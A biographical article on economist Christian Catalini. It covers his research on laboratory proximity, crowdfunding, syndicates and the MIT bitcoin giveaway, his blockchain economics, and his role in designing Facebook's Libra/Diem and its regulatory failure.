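# Christian Catalini: Career and Ideas from MIT Sloan to Libra, Lightspark and the Economics of AI

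## Training in Milan and Toronto, and the ideas behind the later work

Christian Catalini is an economist who works on innovation, start-up finance and digital money. He is a research scientist at MIT's Sloan School of Management, where he was once a professor and founded the MIT Cryptoeconomics Lab. He also helped design Libra, Facebook's digital currency project (later renamed Diem), and co-founded the payments company Lightspark. In February 2026 he published *Some Simple Economics of AGI* with Xiang Hui and Jane Wu. They argue that growth now depends less on intelligence than on how much AI output humans can check.

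His main posts:

- 2009–10: visiting scholar at Harvard.
- 2012–13: associate director of the Creative Destruction Lab at the University of Toronto.
- 2013: joins the MIT Sloan faculty.
- 2017: founds the MIT Cryptoeconomics Lab.
- February 2018: becomes associate professor at MIT Sloan.
- 2018: joins Facebook's Libra team, and goes on leave from MIT to be head economist of Calibra, the Facebook subsidiary that Quartz's *Christian Catalini* names as his employer.
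- 2020: becomes chief economist of the association behind Libra and Diem.
- May 2022: co-founds Lightspark and becomes its chief strategy officer.
- July 2021 to the present: research scientist at MIT Sloan.

The months come from Stackforce's *Christian Catalini*, an aggregator's copy of an online profile, and are less reliable than the positions themselves. MIT Sloan's own page, *Christian Catalini*, now lists Lightspark among his earlier work.

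Several terms from the later part of that list will recur. A blockchain is a transaction record that many computers share and keep in agreement, with no central bookkeeper. Only approved members keep the record on a permissioned network, while anyone can join a permissionless one. A stablecoin is a digital token whose issuer aims to keep its value fixed against a currency or a basket of currencies, usually by backing it with a reserve of assets. People who hold digital money in self-custody keep the keys themselves instead of leaving them with a company that could freeze or move the money. An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions towards a goal with little step-by-step instruction. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches humans across most cognitive work.

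Catalini came to all of this from research on laboratories, unsigned musicians and start-ups.

### From Bocconi to the Creative Destruction Lab

Catalini took his first degree and his master's at Bocconi University in Milan. Innovation Growth Lab's *Christian Catalini* lists the subjects as international markets and new technologies for the first degree, and the economics and management of new technologies for the master's. He then moved to the University of Toronto's Rotman School of Management for a doctorate in strategic management. He finished it in 2013 under Ajay Agrawal, who studies entrepreneurship and innovation. His thesis, *Three Essays on the Impact of Geographic and Social Proximity on Innovation*, won a dissertation award from the Academy of Management's strategy division in 2014.

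While Catalini was a student, Agrawal started the Creative Destruction Lab, which Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Ajay Agrawal* describes as a not-for-profit programme for early-stage, science-based companies. The name comes from the economist Joseph Schumpeter's idea that economies grow as new products continually destroy and replace old ones. Founders in the programme meet periodically with entrepreneurs, investors and scientists to set short-term milestones. Catalini helped Agrawal set up the lab, served as associate director in its first year and sat on its advisory board until 2018. Wellfound's *Creative Destruction Lab People* lists him as a founder of the lab, but Stanford's page credits only Agrawal.

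The Lab puts scientists who want to build a company in the same room as potential funders. Catalini's thesis was also about how such people come together, specifically who works with whom, and who funds whom, when they are far apart and know little about each other. Economists analyze these choices partly through transaction costs, which are whatever a deal requires of the parties beyond its price, such as the effort of finding a partner, agreeing terms or checking that the other side delivers. The effort of finding a partner is called a search cost. Another factor is information asymmetry, which means that one party knows something relevant that the other doesn't. For example, founders usually know more about their start-up than its investors do.

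### Laboratories on the Jussieu campus

The effect of proximity on research is hard to measure because laboratories that want to collaborate ask for space near each other. A simple comparison of near and distant pairs therefore counts joint work that would have happened anyway as an effect of proximity. *Microgeography and the Direction of Inventive Activity* (Catalini, 2018) gets around this problem by studying laboratory moves forced by asbestos removal. Catalini had a draft by 2012, before he finished his doctorate.

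Builders had used asbestos throughout the Jussieu campus in Paris, home of the Université Pierre et Marie Curie. In 1996, after a report by the medical research institute INSERM on the cancer risk, the French government banned the material from public buildings. A separate public body took charge of the removal and relocated laboratories in five large waves over 17 years. It prioritized cost and ease of moving, so theorists tended to move early and groups with heavy instruments late. Laboratories often got short notice and had little say over where they went, and many complained.

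The moves were therefore close to random. Before they began, laboratories in the same building were 2.75 times as likely to collaborate as laboratories in different ones. During the moves, they were only 14% more likely to do so, a statistically insignificant difference and roughly what one would expect once laboratories could no longer choose their neighbours. Catalini also found no rise in joint work just before two laboratories became neighbours, which would have suggested that they had lobbied for the move. He acknowledges that this still falls short of random assignment.

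The data cover 39,527 publications from 1980 to 2010, which he matched to laboratories and buildings. The removal brought 383 pairs of laboratories into the same building and split up 248. He then used a method called difference-in-differences, which compares how a pair changes after a move with how other pairs change over the same years:

collaboration = pair effect + year effect + β × (1 if a move has put the pair in the same building, otherwise 0) + error

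The pair effect controls for whatever is constant about two laboratories, including their influence on campus, and the year effect controls for changes that affect all laboratories. β then measures the effect of becoming neighbours.

Catalini estimates that moving into the same building makes two laboratories 3.5 times more likely to collaborate. Joint papers remain rare even among new neighbours, because the move raises the chance that a pair will publish together in a given year by only about 1.5 percentage points, in a sample where 0.4% of pairs do so each year. Little changes until two years or more after the move.

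Neighbours may collaborate because proximity helps them discover each other's research, which lowers search costs, or because it makes meetings and coordination easier, which lowers what Catalini calls execution costs. Pairs that the moves separated help to distinguish the two explanations. Collaboration should fall after separation if easy meetings matter most, but survive if discovery does, since scientists don't forget each other. Catalini found no significant fall, and he found the effect of new proximity mainly among pairs with little overlap in topics or cited literature, who were the least likely to have met at a conference. He concludes that search costs are the bigger obstacle. The evidence for this is weaker than for the headline number, because the separation estimates are too noisy to rule out a sizeable drop and the estimates for low-overlap pairs are significant only at the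 loose 10% level.

Clancy, who writes the newsletter *What's New Under the Sun*, concludes that being close matters a great deal for starting a working relationship and much less for keeping one going. But when pairs did collaborate, neighbours were 1.36 times more likely to produce a paper in the top quarter by citations, and separated pairs produced fewer such papers. After five years or more, neighbours were also 20% more similar in the references they cited, while separated laboratories became less similar.

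### Friends, family and strangers on Sellaband

The internet should make search easy for everyone, and early crowdfunding was a good test of whether it did. Sellaband, a website that opened in Amsterdam in 2006, let musicians without a record contract sell shares in a future album at $10 each. The money stayed in escrow until an artist had sold 5,000 shares, raising $50,000. The artist then made the album, and the artist, funders and site split the revenue equally.

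For *Crowdfunding* (2014), Agrawal, Catalini and Avi Goldfarb, another Toronto economist, obtained the company's record of every investment up to September 2009. Some 4,700 artists had attracted at least one investment, but only 34 had reached the target, and those 34 had taken 73% of all the money. On average, each of them needed about a year and 609 funders. The average distance between artist and funder was about 5,000 km (4,831 km in a 2010 version by Agrawal and colleagues). This was striking because offline backers of very young ventures mostly stay close to home, where they can meet the founder and keep an eye on progress.

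Distance still mattered. Local people were about three times as likely as distant ones to fund a given artist (3% against 0.9%), and distant funders waited for others to invest first. Among everyone who eventually backed an artist, the chance of investing in a given week was 4.1% while the artist had raised less than $10,000, and 8.4 percentage points higher once the total had passed $40,000. Local funders showed no such rise.

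Catalini and his co-authors suspected that friends and family explained the difference between local and distant funders. They had no direct record of who knew whom, so they counted a funder as a friend or relative if this artist was the first they had backed and had received their largest investment, and if they had backed no more than three others. Eighteen of the artists then marked the funders they had known beforehand, and the rule had identified 84% of them. Most of this difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for friends and family, who tend to live near the artist.

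Friends might be better than other investors at spotting a good artist or at monitoring what the artist did with the opportunity. Agrawal and colleagues separated these two possibilities by looking at people who invested in the same artist more than once. From the second investment on, friends behaved much like everyone else, which suggests that friendship mattered for finding the artist and hardly at all for monitoring. This matches the Jussieu result, where the tie also mattered mainly at the start.

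If strangers wait until others have invested, an artist without friends to put in the first few thousand dollars may never reach those strangers, however good the songs are. The authors rightly offer this as speculation, because a sample of 34 artists who all succeeded can't show what held back the thousands who didn't.

### Syndicates: paying someone to look closely

A wrong guess about a musician costs $10. Buying shares in start-ups is riskier, and information asymmetry is a bigger problem. Each member of the crowd puts in a small amount and gets the same terms as everyone else, so nobody has much reason to investigate. Instead, people rely on visible signs, such as a famous university or a well-known adviser, or copy each other.

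One answer is a syndicate, in which an experienced investor, the lead, finds and examines a start-up, then invites others to invest alongside. In return, the lead receives a share of any profit (the "carry"). Agrawal, Catalini and Goldfarb (2016) write in *Are Syndicates the Killer App of Equity Crowdfunding?* that this shifts the crowd's attention from start-ups to lead investors. Leads are easier to judge because they bring repeated deals and have a reputation to lose, while a start-up raises money only occasionally.

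Catalini tested the idea with Xiang Hui, his later co-author on the AGI paper. They had a first version in 2017, and MIT Sloan still listed the study as a working paper, under a new title, in January 2025. The 2018 version, *Online Syndicates and Startup Investment* (Catalini and Hui, 2018), is the one described here, and it uses a simple model. An investor who invests alone earns the best return available through their own contacts, minus a cost of mentoring and monitoring that grows with distance. An investor who follows a lead earns (1 − τ) times the return from the lead's contacts and monitoring, where τ is the carry. Following is the better choice when the lead's reach adds more to the return than the carry takes away. The carry averaged 13% on AngelList, the leading American platform and the source of their data.

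AngelList introduced syndicates without warning, so investors already on the site could not adjust beforehand. Catalini and Hui compared the same investors before and after the change and found that capital flowing to start-ups outside California rose by 33%. The gain depended on leads with professional contacts in both California and the other region, while leads who knew only local people had trouble attracting money from distant investors.

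Using the platform's 2017 valuations, Catalini and Hui found that start-ups outside California backed by a lead were 36.9% more likely than ordinary deals to show above-median returns. For start-ups that looked weak on paper, the figure was 68.5%, which fits the idea that leads see something the crowd misses. These gains were unrealized, since most of the companies had not yet been sold or gone public. Leads also mentor the companies they back, so some of the difference may come from that help rather than better picking.

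Catalini and Hui tested how the crowd decides which lead to trust by sending messages to more than 26,000 potential investors who had never invested on the platform. Each message showed three leads drawn at random from a pool of 21. Some recipients saw only names, pictures and profile links. Others also saw a lead's past investments and their outcomes, an endorsement from an industry insider, the number of the lead's connections, or how closely the lead was connected to the recipient. Past results and endorsements made no difference to whether people viewed a lead's profile. The number of connections did, but only for recipients who already had a direct or second-degree tie to the lead. Because the experiment measured profile views by newcomers, its results may not apply to investment decisions or to experienced investors.

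## MIT Sloan: the bitcoin experiment, the economics of blockchain and the Cryptoeconomics Lab

Catalini joined the MIT Sloan faculty in 2013. By July 2017 he held the Fred Kayne career development chair in entrepreneurship, according to MIT News' *Bitcoin study*, and MIT Sloan lists the Theodore T. Miller chair among his former posts. In 2018 he became a faculty research fellow at the National Bureau of Economic Research. He left the faculty in about 2021.

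Catalini's crowdfunding research had used existing records from Sellaband and AngelList. At MIT, two students gave him the chance to watch a new technology reach a whole campus and to randomize who got it first.

### $100 in bitcoin for every undergraduate

Bitcoin is a digital currency that runs on a permissionless blockchain. In 2014 few shops accepted it. Its price rose from $14 at the start of 2013 to $1,147 that December, then fell to $214 in early 2015.

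Jeremy Rubin, a second-year student, wanted to give $100 in bitcoin to every computer science student at MIT and see what happened. Dan Elitzer, an MBA student who had just started the MIT Bitcoin Club, persuaded him to include all undergraduates. MIT's student newspaper, The Tech, reported in *Pair raises $500K, preparing to rain bitcoins on undergrads* (2014) that by late April 2014 they had commitments of more than $500,000 from about 25 donors. Half came from Alexander Morcos, an MIT graduate who had co-founded the trading firm Hudson River Trading. Rubin first took the idea to Elitzer in March 2014, and the students signed up that autumn, although some accounts of Catalini's career date the experiment to 2013.

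Catalini and Catherine Tucker, MIT Sloan professors who had both taught Elitzer, turned the giveaway into a formal study with the approval of MIT's institutional review board, which vets research on people. The approval was partly meant to protect students, as Elitzer and Rubin recalled in *That Time We Gave $500,000 in Bitcoin to College Kids* (2017). Rubin was already fighting the state of New Jersey over an earlier bitcoin project and didn't want other students to end up in similar trouble. Quartz fairly credits Catalini with designing the research, but the idea for the giveaway and the money came through the students.

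All 4,494 undergraduates could take part. They had five days to join a waiting list, answer a survey and set up a digital wallet, the software or service used to hold and spend bitcoin. The 3,108 who did so received $100 each, or about $311,000 in total, well below the half-million in the headlines.

In *Seeding the S-Curve?* (2016), Catalini and Tucker treated the first 777 students to sign up, a quarter of the total, as natural early adopters. The label seems reasonable, since these students were more likely to be top programmers, to have released a mobile app and to use new payment apps. A randomly chosen half of all participants got their bitcoin in early November, and the rest got theirs two weeks later. Nobody had told the students that there would be two groups or explained the delay.

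Every participant received bitcoin, so the researchers couldn't measure who adopted it. Instead, they used wallet companies' records and the public blockchain to see which students gave it up by converting their coins to dollars within two weeks of receiving them.

| Share cashing out within two weeks | Bitcoin on time | Bitcoin two weeks late |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter to sign up | 10.8% | 18.3% |
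| Everyone else | 9.8% | 9.6% |

The delay made no difference to most students, but it nearly doubled the rate at which early adopters cashed out. *Science* published Catalini and Tucker's two-page account, *When Early Adopters Don't Adopt*, in July 2017.

### Why the enthusiasts left

The effect was at least as strong among students with a credit card or a recent internship, which suggests that a shortage of money doesn't explain why early adopters would sign up and cash out quickly. Early adopters also sold at no better prices than anyone else, so they don't seem to have known something about the price. The effect also held among students who had never used bitcoin, so it can't just reflect experienced users moving coins to a wallet they already had.

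Catalini and Tucker think the explanation is identity. Some people enjoy being first with a technology, and they lose interest when they see ordinary classmates get it before them. If so, the effect should be strongest where students could easily see who had bitcoin. To test this, they estimated

log-odds of cashing out = a + β₁ × early adopter + β₂ × delayed + β₃ × (early adopter and delayed) + controls

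where each of the three variables is 1 if the description fits the student and 0 if it doesn't. β₃ captures how much more the delay affected early adopters than other students. Converted to a ratio of odds, it was about 2.0 for the full sample, 4.3 in small dorms, 1.7 in larger ones and 1.2 for students living off campus. The last two are statistically insignificant.

The pattern fits the identity explanation, but the off-campus estimate is so imprecise that the true effect there could be as large as the average in dorms. The working paper and MIT News also present 4.3 as the ratio between delayed early adopters and ordinary students who got bitcoin on time, but that figure compares only the effects of the delay. The ratio between those two groups, calculated from the paper's coefficients, is about 2.9.

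The early adopters' exit seems to have spread to other students. After 225 days, dorms where an above-median share of early adopters had waited had 45% fewer active bitcoin users than other dorms. Late adopters may have relied on their more technical neighbours to show them how bitcoin worked, or may have copied them. This result is less certain than the cash-out rates because it compares dorms, and there are far fewer dorms than students.

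Elitzer and Rubin had hoped to create a place where people paid with bitcoin, but that mostly didn't happen. A few local merchants accepted it, but Elitzer had to leave the campus store to get a phone signal before he could pay for a hat. By February 2016, 39% of the students had cashed out, 48% still held their original coins and only 13% were regularly active. By July 2017, the original $100 in bitcoin was worth more than $700.

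### What students said about privacy and what they did

During sign-up, the students rated how much they minded their peers, the wallet company or the government being able to trace their payments. Susan Athey, a Stanford economist, worked with Catalini and Tucker to compare those ratings with the students' choices. The newest version of their study is Athey, Catalini and colleagues (2026), *The Digital Privacy Paradox and Choice Architecture*, in *MIS Quarterly*. Its two main findings concern the order in which students saw the wallets and the effect of a reassuring text. The effect sizes below come from the first version, the working paper by Athey, Catalini and Tucker (2017), *The Digital Privacy Paradox*.

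The sign-up page showed four wallets in random order. Some were bank-like: a company held the bitcoin and could see every payment. When a bank-like wallet was listed first, 78% of students chose one, compared with 65% when it was lower. Electrum, an open-source wallet that works without such a company, was chosen by 12% of students when it was first and 8% when it wasn't. About 29% of students chose a wallet that kept payments private from companies when one was listed first, 13 percentage points more than when none was. Students who had said they cared about privacy were no less affected by the order. Half the students also saw a table comparing the wallets' strengths and weaknesses, which barely weakened the effect.

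For the second finding, half the students read about PGP, a program that encrypts messages. It protected only the message in which a student sent the organizers a wallet address, not later payments. Yet students who had read about it did less to protect themselves. The share using a mixing service, which pools payments to obscure who paid whom, fell by about 1 percentage point from 2.3%. Among students with bank-like wallets, those who had read about PGP were also 3.8 points less likely to keep their wallet separate from their bank account. Athey and colleagues suspect that the text gave students a false sense of security, but call these results only suggestive.

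The analysis also leaves out students who had abandoned bitcoin, which is another reason for caution. Catalini and Tucker found that the same text cut the odds of cashing out within two weeks by 27%, so the students who remained in the two groups may have differed in more than what they had read.

A third finding in the 2017 version drew attention because it involved pizza. When the researchers asked students for their friends' email addresses, 5% gave only invalid ones. When the same students could get a free pizza for answering, the figure fell to 2.5%. But the question had also changed, from naming five friends whose bitcoin addresses the student wanted to know to naming three friends to share the pizza with. People may find the second request more natural, so the free pizza may not explain the whole drop.

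Athey and colleagues see two possible explanations for the gap between words and behaviour. People may need more protection than a privacy notice and a choice, because trivial obstacles push them away from what they want. Or they may never have valued privacy very much, and said they did because a survey answer requires no sacrifice. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because both predict the same choices.

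MIT undergraduates are an unusual group to study. More than a third of the participants studied computer science, about three-quarters lived in dorms and all got the money for free. Random assignment makes the comparison between students who got the money on time and those who got it late credible for this campus, but it can't show how large the effect would be among people who buy a product themselves and rarely see who else has it. Catalini and Tucker acknowledge that dorm life may have amplified the effect, and they tested only one length of delay. The wallet result probably applies more widely, because if students this technical tend to pick whatever is at the top of a page, there is little reason to expect the general public to choose more carefully.

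### One sale, with and without an intermediary

During these studies, Catalini was also working on a theory of what blockchains are good for. *Some Simple Economics of the Blockchain* (2016), which he wrote with University of Toronto economist Joshua Gans, identifies two costs that the technology can lower. The first is the cost of verification, or confirming a transaction's attributes, such as who owns an asset and whether payment was made. The second is the cost of networking, or starting and running a marketplace or platform without handing control to a central intermediary. The computing journal *Communications of the ACM* published the final version of the paper in 2020.

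Suppose Ana in Lisbon sells a used guitar to Ben in Boston for $500. They have never met, so they use an online marketplace. The marketplace and its payment partners check that Ben has the money, stop him from spending the same $500 elsewhere, credit Ana and keep the record both would rely on in a dispute. In return, the marketplace takes a fee. It also collects data on both of them and can close Ana's account at will.

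To send Ana $500 in bitcoin, Ben signs a message with his private key, a secret number. Computers across the network check the signature and use the ledger to confirm that the coins are his and that he hasn't already spent them. Some of these computers, called miners, compete to add batches of valid payments to the ledger. Once they have added several more batches, reversing the payment becomes extremely expensive. Ana can check all this herself without knowing Ben or trusting his bank. Miners charge fees, but no single company controls the payment.

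Miners also earn new bitcoins, and this reward affects the cost of networking. A conventional marketplace spends heavily to attract buyers and sellers before it is much use to either. Once they join, the owner can raise fees, because a seller who leaves loses access to all the buyers. Bitcoin has no owner to make that investment or profit from it later. People contribute computing power because the network pays them in its own currency, which tends to gain value as more people want it.

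Catalini and Gans argue that such marketplaces have more competition and lower barriers to entry, since participants can invest in shared infrastructure without giving an operator market power. In a 2017 *Forbes* article, Catalini made a similar case for open blockchains over closed corporate ledgers. He and Gans also accept that decentralization creates its own inefficiencies and governance problems. For example, many computers repeat work that one company could do once, and nobody has the authority to refund Ben if he sends his coins to the wrong address.

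The bigger limitation is that a ledger can be used to check its own entries, but not whether the facts people enter from outside are true. It can show that Ben paid, but not that Ana owned the guitar, posted it or described its condition honestly. Someone has to inspect the guitar and record the result, and Ana and Ben then have to trust that person, which brings back an intermediary. In Catalini and Gans's definition, a blockchain therefore makes it cheap to verify ownership of a "native digital asset", one that exists on the ledger itself. If Ana were selling a digital token on the same blockchain, the network could verify both sides of the exchange.

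The MIT experiment also gives a reason to doubt that people will do without intermediaries just because they can. Bitcoin was designed to work without banks, but 71% of the students chose a bank-like wallet. Those wallets were easier to use, and students who chose them were much less likely to cash out.

### Selling tokens before the product exists

In their 2018 paper, *Initial Coin Offerings and the Value of Crypto Tokens*, Catalini and Gans then modeled how a start-up might use a blockchain to raise money. The founder sells digital tokens to cover the cost of building a platform and promises to accept only those tokens as payment on it.

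Before a service exists, its founder doesn't know what customers will pay for it. In the model, as the abstract on MIT's blockchain website explains, buyers compete for the tokens, and their bids reveal how much they value the service. For example, a founder might sell 100 tokens, each good for one month's use. If 100 people value a month at $20 and everyone else values it at less, competition should push the price close to $20, minus a discount for the wait and the risk that the platform never opens. The founder would raise almost $2,000 without having to guess the price. Issuing 200 tokens and charging two per month wouldn't raise more, because each token would be worth half as much.

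This depends on the founder keeping the promise. If buyers expect the founder to issue more tokens later, they will pay less now. The bids also have to reflect demand for the service. Among the MIT students, 35% were interested in bitcoin mainly as an investment, and almost half never spent or sold what they got. If token buyers behave similarly, a high price may show only that they expect to resell for more. MIT Sloan now lists a June 2025 working paper by the same two authors, *Financing Ventures with Fungible Tokens*. Its number in the series dates from 2018, so it is probably a revision of this model.

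### The Cryptoeconomics Lab

Catalini founded the MIT Cryptoeconomics Lab in 2017 to bring economists and computer scientists together. A blockchain needs both, because its security depends on the software and on whether the people running it earn more by following the rules than by cheating. The lab is separate from MIT's Digital Currency Initiative, which grew out of Elitzer and Rubin's project and does its own research on digital money.

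The bitcoin experiment and the first version of the blockchain paper both predate the lab, and its output is hard to separate from Catalini's own. After the coin-offering model, he and Tucker wrote in 2018 about what cheap verification means for competition law. In 2019, he studied the design of blockchain-based financial systems with the economists Ravi Jagadeesan and Scott Duke Kominers. Their 2020 paper looked at the security of proof of stake, in which people deposit their own coins for the right to validate transactions. MIT Sloan still runs a six-week online course on the economics of blockchain that draws on Catalini's research, with sessions scheduled through 2027.

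## Designing Libra and Diem, and co-founding Lightspark

Catalini came to Facebook through a conversation about a small experiment with Morgan Beller, who was at first the only person at the company working on blockchain. They discussed whether a digital currency could bring financial services to people who lacked them, starting in a single region. Catalini then visited Facebook's headquarters and met David Marcus, a former PayPal president who was running the Messenger app. The visit probably took place by May 2018, when Marcus moved from Messenger to a new blockchain division. In a late-2019 interview with the podcast Unchained, Catalini recalled realizing that he would have to leave MIT and work on the project full time if he wanted to help shape it.

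Facebook kept the work quiet, but in May 2019 CoinDesk's *MIT's Christian Catalini Said to Be Working on Facebook's Cryptocurrency* cited two unnamed people who said he was on leave from MIT and working at Facebook. After the launch announcement in June, he appeared in public as head economist of Calibra, the subsidiary building a digital wallet for the new currency. By August 2020 he was chief economist of the Libra Association, the Geneva body that governed the project, and he kept the post after it became the Diem Association.

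Catalini is often described as a co-creator of Libra, though some accounts give that credit to Beller, Marcus and Kevin Weil, Calibra's head of product. His part is clearest in the design of the reserve behind the coin. *What is Libra?* by Segendorf, Eklööf and colleagues (2019), who were staff at Sweden's central bank, cites the paper on the reserve as "Catalini et al." *The Libra Blockchain* by Amsden, Arora and colleagues (2019) also names him, but it lists all 53 people alphabetically, so the list doesn't show who did what.

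### A coin with a basket of currencies behind it

Facebook announced Libra on 18 June 2019 and planned to launch it the following year. The main use would be sending money across borders. Catalini told Unchained that people paid about 7% on average to send money home, and as much as 20% or 30% on some routes within Africa. He wanted to bring the cost as close to zero as possible.

Suppose Maria wants to send €100 from Madrid to her brother abroad. She would buy Libra from an authorized reseller and send the coins to his phone, and he would sell them to another reseller for local money. Resellers would get new coins by paying their full value into the reserve. When they returned coins, the association would destroy them and pay out the same value. The number of coins would therefore depend on demand. In OMFIF's *Libra and the global monetary system* (2019), Catalini compared this to a currency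 board, an institution that issues money only against foreign currency it already holds.

The reserve would hold bank deposits and short-term government debt in several currencies. Facebook proposed a mix of 50% dollars, 18% euros, 14% yen, 11% pounds and 7% Singapore dollars, according to its letter to the German legislator Fabio De Masi, which Reuters reported on 20 September 2019.

A coin like this still moves against every currency in the basket. Take one worth $1, with 50 cents of dollars behind it and 50 cents' worth of the other four currencies. If the dollar rises 10% against all of them, the coin's value in dollars becomes

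0.50 + 0.50 / 1.10 ≈ 0.955

If a coin is backed half by dollars and half by euros, and the dollar rises 10% against the euro, an American holder loses about 4.5% in dollars, while a holder in the euro area gains 5% in euros. Catalini didn't dispute this. He told Unchained that a global stablecoin was "an oxymoron", since people in different places buy different things at different prices. The basket was meant to spread risk and avoid tying the coin to one country.

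Libra holders would earn no interest. The association would spend the reserve's income on running the system and pay any surplus to its investors, chiefly the founding members, who each had to invest at least $10 million. Segendorf and colleagues point out that safe assets earn little, so Libra would have needed very wide use to cover its costs and leave a profit.

The members would also keep the ledger, each running a computer that stored a copy of the records and helped approve new transactions. The approval method would still work if up to a third of the computers were unavailable or dishonest. A permissioned network was attractive because it could process transactions faster. Bitcoin could handle about 400,000 transactions a day, according to Segendorf and colleagues, while people in Sweden alone made about 10 million card payments a day.

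Catalini told Unchained that no permissionless network could yet work at the size Libra hoped to reach. Well-known companies could get Libra started, because running it badly would damage their reputations. But a closed group of operators reminded him of taxi medallions, the limited licences that protect existing drivers from competition. Libra planned to begin with about 100 members, make them compete with newcomers to operate the network, and move to a permissionless network within five years.

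### Sovereignty, runs, privacy and money laundering

The French finance minister, Bruno Le Maire, objected within minutes of the announcement. In September 2019 he and his German counterpart, Olaf Scholz, declared that "no private entity can claim monetary power". Talmon (2019) gives the full statement in *Germany opposes Facebook's Libra currency on grounds of State sovereignty* and observes that Germany seldom argues from sovereignty. The practical worry was that if people started saving in Libra and setting prices in it, their central bank would have less influence over the economy, because its interest rates apply to its own currency.

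Catalini debated this with Teunis Brosens, an economist at the Dutch bank ING, in the OMFIF discussion. His answer was that people would use Libra for payments and wouldn't hold it for long, so that a small reserve could support a lot of activity:

reserve = payments per year / number of times each coin changes hands per year

For example, if people made $100 billion of payments a year and each coin changed hands 50 times, the reserve would need only $2 billion. Brosens replied that regulators were thinking about what would happen if people did save in Libra. Saved coins would not change hands, so the reserve would have to be much larger.

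Brosens had the stronger argument here. Libra would be most tempting as savings in countries with the weakest central banks. If a country's currency lost half its value against the basket, savings in Libra would double in local money. The association could design the coin for payments, but it couldn't make people spend it.

A large reserve also raised the problem of runs. The association would buy large amounts of government debt as Libra grew, and sell large amounts if many holders redeemed their coins at once. *The Libra reserve, discussion of background documents* (Marginal Revolution, 2019) adds that full backing covered only the association's own coins. Other firms could take deposits in Libra and lend most of them out, as banks do with dollars, and the association might have no power to stop them.

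Catalini said that resellers and exchanges would check their customers' identities to guard against money laundering. But people could also hold Libra in self-custody, and he hoped that small, cash-like payments made this way would help people without strong identity documents. Officials find such payments the hardest to police. Jerome Powell, chair of the US Federal Reserve, told Congress in July 2019 that he had serious concerns about money laundering, consumer protection and financial stability.

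Facebook's record on privacy was another concern. Catalini promised that Calibra would keep financial data separate from social data and wouldn't use it to sell advertising. His MIT Sloan colleague Michael Cusumano liked the idea of an open platform but thought Facebook would control this one. In *Libra co-creator explains, defends Facebook's cryptocurrency*, he told Stackpole that neither the government nor users trusted the company with detailed records of what people bought and saved.

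The G7 Working Group on Stablecoins gave the official verdict in October 2019, in *Investigating the impact of global stablecoins*. The group accepted that cross-border payments were slow and expensive and that stablecoins might help, but it held that no stablecoin with global reach should start operating until its designers had dealt with the risks.

By then members were leaving, and PayPal, Visa, Mastercard, Stripe, eBay, Mercado Pago and Booking Holdings all dropped out before the association's first formal meeting that month, where 21 members signed up. Catalini admitted this was a setback, because payment companies would have helped people move money into and out of Libra. He attributed the departures to pressure on regulated companies and said those that left could still build on the network later without being members.

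### Concessions, a new name and a sale

The association gave up the investors' dividends first. According to FXStreet (2019), it had quietly removed the dividends from its white paper by December 2019, so that the reserve's income would go only towards costs, low fees and growth.

In April 2020, the association made a much larger revision, planning separate coins for individual currencies, such as a digital dollar and a digital euro, each backed by assets in that currency. The original Libra would become a bundle of fixed amounts of these coins, mainly for payments to countries without their own coin. In *Economics and the Reserve* (2020), the Diem Association even offered to let regulators or the International Monetary Fund control the bundle's contents.

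This answered the French and German objection better than the Swiss-based basket had, since a digital euro would leave the European Central Bank in charge of the euro. It did less for countries with weak currencies, whose citizens might want to save in digital dollars at least as much as in Libra. The association responded by making wallets and exchanges obey local limits on moving money abroad.

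To deal with runs, the association set rules for the reserve. At least 80% would be in highly rated government debt due within three months, and the rest in cash, which it would sweep overnight into funds holding similar debt. A capital buffer would absorb losses. In a crisis, the association might delay redemptions or charge people who wanted their money immediately. These measures would give it time to sell assets, but they could backfire, because people who expect a delay have a reason to redeem before it starts.

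The association also hoped that central banks would eventually issue their own digital currencies, which could replace its coins and make the reserve unnecessary. Catalini had described the same future to Unchained months earlier, so he probably didn't see this part as a retreat.

The Libra Association (2020) also dropped its plan to become permissionless, a change that was harder to reconcile with what Catalini had said before. It said it would preserve the economic benefits of an open network by letting new members compete to join, but its existing members and their regulators would still decide who got in. It also planned to cap what people could hold and send in self-custody. Catalini defended the new design in August 2020 in the Technology Policy Institute's *Digital Payments, Crypto, and Libra* (2020). He emphasized that different companies could build compatible services on Libra and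 that customers could easily switch between them, which is a narrower kind of openness than letting anyone help run the network.

Fortune (2020) reported that the association was seeking a Swiss payments licence and hoped to be ready by late 2020. But by November it had shrunk the project again and was planning to start with a single dollar coin. In December it took the name Diem. In May 2021 it withdrew its Swiss application and moved its headquarters to the United States, where Silvergate, a California bank, was going to issue the coin. The Federal Reserve and the Treasury didn't support the launch. In January 2022 the association sold its assets to Silvergate for a reported $200 million. Silvergate wrote off the investment a year later and closed soon afterwards.

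### Why it failed

Citing risk, the US Treasury and other financial regulators recommended in November 2021 that only insured banks issue stablecoins. They also worried about the power a large commercial company might gain by combining its business with a widely used currency. When Diem sold its assets, its chief executive, Stuart Levey, said talks with federal regulators had made clear that the project couldn't go ahead.

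Marcus thinks the risks were a pretext. In a post on X in November 2024, he wrote that Diem had answered every legal and regulatory objection and that it ended for purely political reasons. Marcus, who wasn't present at the conversation, said that Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen warned Powell in 2021 that approving Diem would be political suicide, and that the Federal Reserve then discouraged the banks involved.

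Catalini put more of the blame on the project itself. His essay *Stripe's Tempo And The Ghost Of Facebook's Libra's Past* appeared in *Forbes* in September 2025, just after Stripe, one of the companies that abandoned Libra in 2019, announced a payments blockchain called Tempo. He wrote that Libra's team had suffered from hubris and gradually given up the openness that made the idea worthwhile. Payment Expert's *Libra co-creator warns Stripe's Tempo risks rebuilding old power in new code* (2025) describes a thread on X in which he warned that a network with "a single throat to choke" invites pressure and capture.

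In a passage in CryptoSlate's *Critics argue Stripe's blockchain ambitions clashes with crypto decentralization*, Catalini wrote that Stripe's Tempo blockchain will almost certainly succeed if Libra failed only because of bad timing, since regulators have become friendlier. But if Libra failed because "any system with a single architect is built on a fatal flaw", he wrote, Stripe is repeating the mistake. The headline of DL News' *Stripe's Tempo blockchain 'doomed to fail,' says Libra co-creator* makes this sound like a firmer prediction than it is.

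Marcus's account of who stopped Diem is compatible with Catalini's account of why they were able to. The last version of Diem was a dollar coin from an American bank, so the original objection about a private world currency hardly applied to it. In July 2025, the United States passed a law that lets private companies issue dollar stablecoins, although it makes this difficult for large companies outside finance. That suggests the remaining problem was Facebook. Whether one sees opposition to Facebook's involvement as political or as a reasonable fear of concentrated power depends largely on how much one trusts the company.

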